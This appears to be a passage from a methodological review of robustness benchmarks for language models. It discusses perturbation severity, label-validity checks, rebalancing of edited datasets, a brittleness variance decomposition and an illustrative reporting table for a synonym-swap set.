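The 68 named edits in *perturber* fall into 11 families, one of which is a control that returns the text unchanged. Each name refers to a fixed rule, and unless an edit uses a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same output. This matters because "typos" can mean a much harsher edit in one study than in another. But the same rule can still affect datasets differently. For example, a synonym edit may insert common words into film reviews but only obscure ones into legal texts.

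### Measuring how severe each edit was

Most studies report the severity setting they chose rather than how much each question actually changed. At its default setting, Brittlebench's typo edit gives each word a 50% chance of an error, so a ten-word question usually gets between three and seven errors. Two questions edited at the same setting can therefore differ a lot in how readable they are.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, sorts items by the severity achieved instead. A language model edited the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at five requested levels each. Six kinds of edit should keep the answer: paraphrases, noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer.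 For most of these, the severity of an edit is

$$s = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total length of the two texts. Replacing a 10-letter word in a 100-character text with a completely different 10-letter word gives $1 - 180/200 = 0.1$. If an edit requested at level 3 measures as level 2, Golsefid records it as level 2.

This shows where a model starts to fail. Golsefid defines the collapse point as the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unedited problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 89.3% of the unedited problems, so its threshold was 71.4%. When the edits added irrelevant sentences, it fell below that threshold at level 1, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini never fell below theirs. All four models, which date from 2024 and 2025, collapsed on conflicting instructions, but none did on paraphrases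 or new formatting.

The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much an edit alters meaning or word rarity. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but alters fewer characters than changing it to "excellent". The levels also have different cut-offs for each kind of edit, so level 3 noise isn't equivalent to level 3 formatting. For a synonym-swap set, sorting items by their measured fall in log word frequency would be more useful. If rare words cause the errors, accuracy should decline as the fall in frequency grows.

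### Checking the labels

Golsefid's edited problems had to pass several automatic checks. One confirmed that the numbers needed for the answer were still there. For four kinds of edit, a language model checked that the new text entailed the original. For most kinds, a language model also judged whether the edit made the intended change, for instance whether an added sentence was irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed. Some candidates also had to reach a required length, so not all the rejected ones were invalid. No one manually checked a sample, so the error rate among the accepted problems is unknown.

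*perturber* comes with a check of whether each edit preserves meaning. Llama 3.3 judged 313 pairs of original and edited texts, three times each:

| Edits | Judged to have the same meaning (%) |
|---|---|
| Formatting, equivalent notation, padding at the ends | 100 |
| Word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms | 74 |
| All edits meant to preserve meaning (average) | 67 |
| Edits meant to change the content (average) | 15 |

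The low figure in the last row shows that the judge didn't approve everything. The check also exposed two defects in the edits, which the developers fixed but don't describe. However, all the pairs come from just six texts, so the figures for individual edits mean little. The judge also made at least one doubtful decision, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

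Romanou and colleagues report a much higher rate of acceptable edits than the 74% in *perturber*. GPT-5 checked 2,400 items with the four riskiest word-level edits and found only five (0.2%) in which the edit had removed or changed something needed for the answer, for example by breaking up a phrase like "greater than". The rates differ partly because *perturber* tests whether two texts mean the same, while Romanou and colleagues test whether the recorded answer still holds, which is what matters for a test item's label.

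The true failure rate may be higher than 0.2%. On a smaller sample, GPT-5's judgments matched those of three expert annotators 94% of the time. If GPT-5 approved nearly everything in that sample too, the experts must have rejected most of the 6% where they disagreed with it.

### Balancing what remains

After the invalid items are removed, the rest may have a different mix of labels or topics from the original. A researcher can discard surplus items until the proportions match, as SugarCrepe does with plausibility and grammar scores, or keep every item and weight the results. Weighting keeps all the data, whereas matching a set of 600 negative and 400 positive reviews to a balanced original would mean discarding 200 negative ones.

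The mix of edit types also needs to be controlled. Golsefid's set has 818 formatting tests and 389 unanswerable problems, so a plain average gives formatting about twice the weight. The mix also affects how average accuracy changes with the level of editing. Average accuracy for o4-mini falls from 98% on unedited problems to 65% at level 5, but level 5 includes problems with an impossible premise, and o4-mini recognised fewer than one in ten of those. Its accuracy stayed at 96% or higher on paraphrases, noise, formatting and added text, even when weighted towards the most severe edits.

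Selection could also distort the curves for single kinds of edit. The baseline covers all 100 problems, but each level includes only the edited versions that passed the checks. Comparing each edited version with its own original would remove this difference.

### Separating hard items from sensitive models

Romanou and colleagues tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in points, for some of the edits when the prompt contained no examples. A negative number is a gain.

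| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Free paraphrase by GPT-4o | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −3.2 |

The most damaging edit depends on the model. Changes to words and spacing lowered scores most for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both leading models in 2025, while quotation marks lowered them most for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages are uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from typing errors runs from 4 to 17 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. In a separate comparison, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss across three of the edits only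 slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Paraphrasing the questions had little negative effect on most models' performance, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewording made them more standard and therefore easier. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it because they don't measure word frequency.

The 63% figure for changed rankings counts any change in the order of the six open models after a single edit, although *perturber* describes these changes as reversals between two models.

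To separate difficulty from sensitivity, Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right on version $j$ of item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{Y}_i$ be its average over all versions of that item. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})$$

where $n$ is the number of items. The first term is large when some items are consistently harder than others. The second is large when the model's success on the same item depends on the version. The second term's share of the total is the brittleness score.

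Two models can have the same accuracy but different brittleness scores. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. The first solves every version of 80 out of 100 items and no version of the other 20. Its total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, all of it from difficulty, so its brittleness score is zero. The second solves every version of 60 items and half the versions of each of the remaining 40. Its total variance is also 0.16, but $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$ of it comes from differences between versions, so its score is 62.5%.

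The brittleness score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It doesn't show why results differ between versions. Errors caused by wrong labels count as brittleness. So do chance differences between runs, because each version was run only once. Harsher edits would raise the score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same edits.

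An edit can even make the scoring unreliable. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied damaged words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed to run, although the intended logic was often still correct.

In *perturber*, a rule that swaps easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", lowered accuracy on 1,172 science questions by less than one point on average. That small average hides about fifty changed answers on each model, because the edit corrected some answers and made others wrong.

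### Whether robustness is just competence

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, asking each question in 24 ways that combined paraphrases, random characters, different numbers of worked examples and different randomness settings. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

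Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDb, models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews. If a model's 24 answers on each review were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right on only $0.97^{24} \approx 48\%$ of reviews.

Models easily exceed that baseline because their answers to nearly identical questions are never independent. Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is also arithmetic, since a model has fewer items on which its answers can vary as its accuracy approaches 100%. For example, a model that is always right on 94% of reviews and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 97% and a consistency of about 94%.

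A model's competence doesn't fully explain its consistency either. Two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models both scored 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use results from a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score varies between versions. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 63%, but an accuracy of only 4%, which shows that a model can be robust because it fails consistently.

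Ashury-Tahan and colleagues further conclude that different edits act as interchangeable noise, because no choice of edit explained more than 0.5% of the variation in scores. But single right-or-wrong answers vary so much that even a substantial drop explains little. Suppose a model scores about 75%, and an edit applied to half the questions costs it 5 points. The edit then explains only

$$\frac{0.05^2/4}{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.3\%$$

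of the variation. Their result is therefore compatible with drops as large as many of those in Brittlebench. They also didn't test typing errors or deleted words, and they left out closed models because of the cost. Brittlebench's results give little support to the idea that edits are interchangeable, given that quotation marks cost Llama 3.1 8B more than twice as much as typing errors and cost GPT-5 almost nothing.

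In Brittlebench, more than half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA came from the edits. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to models having nearly mastered these benchmarks, but for GPQA, frequent guessing seems a likelier explanation. The nine open models averaged only 45% accuracy on GPQA, and a model that guesses afresh each time has a brittleness score of 100%.

### A reporting table for a synonym-swap set

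Suppose researchers try to edit 2,000 film reviews by replacing words with synonyms, without using any model's errors to choose the replacements. They find enough suitable synonyms for 1,250 reviews. Readers then label the edited reviews, mixed with a sample of unedited ones. These numbers are invented.

| Property | Original set | Perturbed set |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 attempted | 1,250 edited, 1,000 kept |
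| Validity rate (%) | 96 (sample) | 80 |
| Mean log frequency, replaced words and substitutes | 6.5 | 5.7 (paired change −0.8) |
| Drama, comedy, horror (%) | 50, 30, 20 | 44, 30, 26 |
| Negative, positive (%) | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| Majority baseline (%) | 50 | 60 |

The second table gives one model's accuracy under increasingly strict comparisons.

| Comparison | Originals (%) | Edited texts (%) | Drop (points) |
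|---|---|---|---|
| All originals and all 1,250 edited texts | 92.0 | 76.0 | 16.0 |
| All originals and the 1,000 valid texts | 92.0 | 84.0 | 8.0 |
| The 1,000 valid texts and their own originals | 90.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 |
| The same pairs, with both labels weighted equally | 90.5 | 85.0 | 5.5 |
| The 300 valid pairs with no fall in word frequency | 90.0 | 85.0 | 5.0 |

The item counts show that only half of the reviews were kept, so these may not be typical. Their originals were slightly harder for the model, which scored 90% on them and 92% on the full original set. Using only these originals for comparison makes the drop 2 points smaller.

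The validity rate shows how much of the result wrong labels could explain. Removing the invalid texts cuts the drop from 16 points to 8. Readers reject some labels even in unedited reviews, so a sample of these is needed to avoid blaming the edit for the whole 20% of invalid texts.

The topic shares come from running one topic model on the unedited reviews. The share about horror films rose by 6 points. This increase can't cause the paired drop, since both versions of a review are about the same film, but the drop might be different for a more typical mix of films.

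The same method can control for differences in label shares. The edits lower the model's accuracy by 8 points on negative reviews (from 88% to 80%) and by 3 on positive ones (from 93% to 90%). Because negative reviews are overrepresented, weighting the two labels equally reduces the overall drop from 6 points to 5.5. The model's 84% accuracy on the edited reviews is also well above the 60% it would get by calling every review negative.

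Readers also need to know how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, 90 correct answers became wrong and 30 wrong ones became right. The net loss is 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The frequency line shows that the substitutes are about 2.2 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler, which makes rarity a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out. Pairs with no fall in frequency provide a more direct test, and their drop of 5 points suggests that rarity contributes little. But with only 300 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so rare words could still account for much of the drop in the full set.
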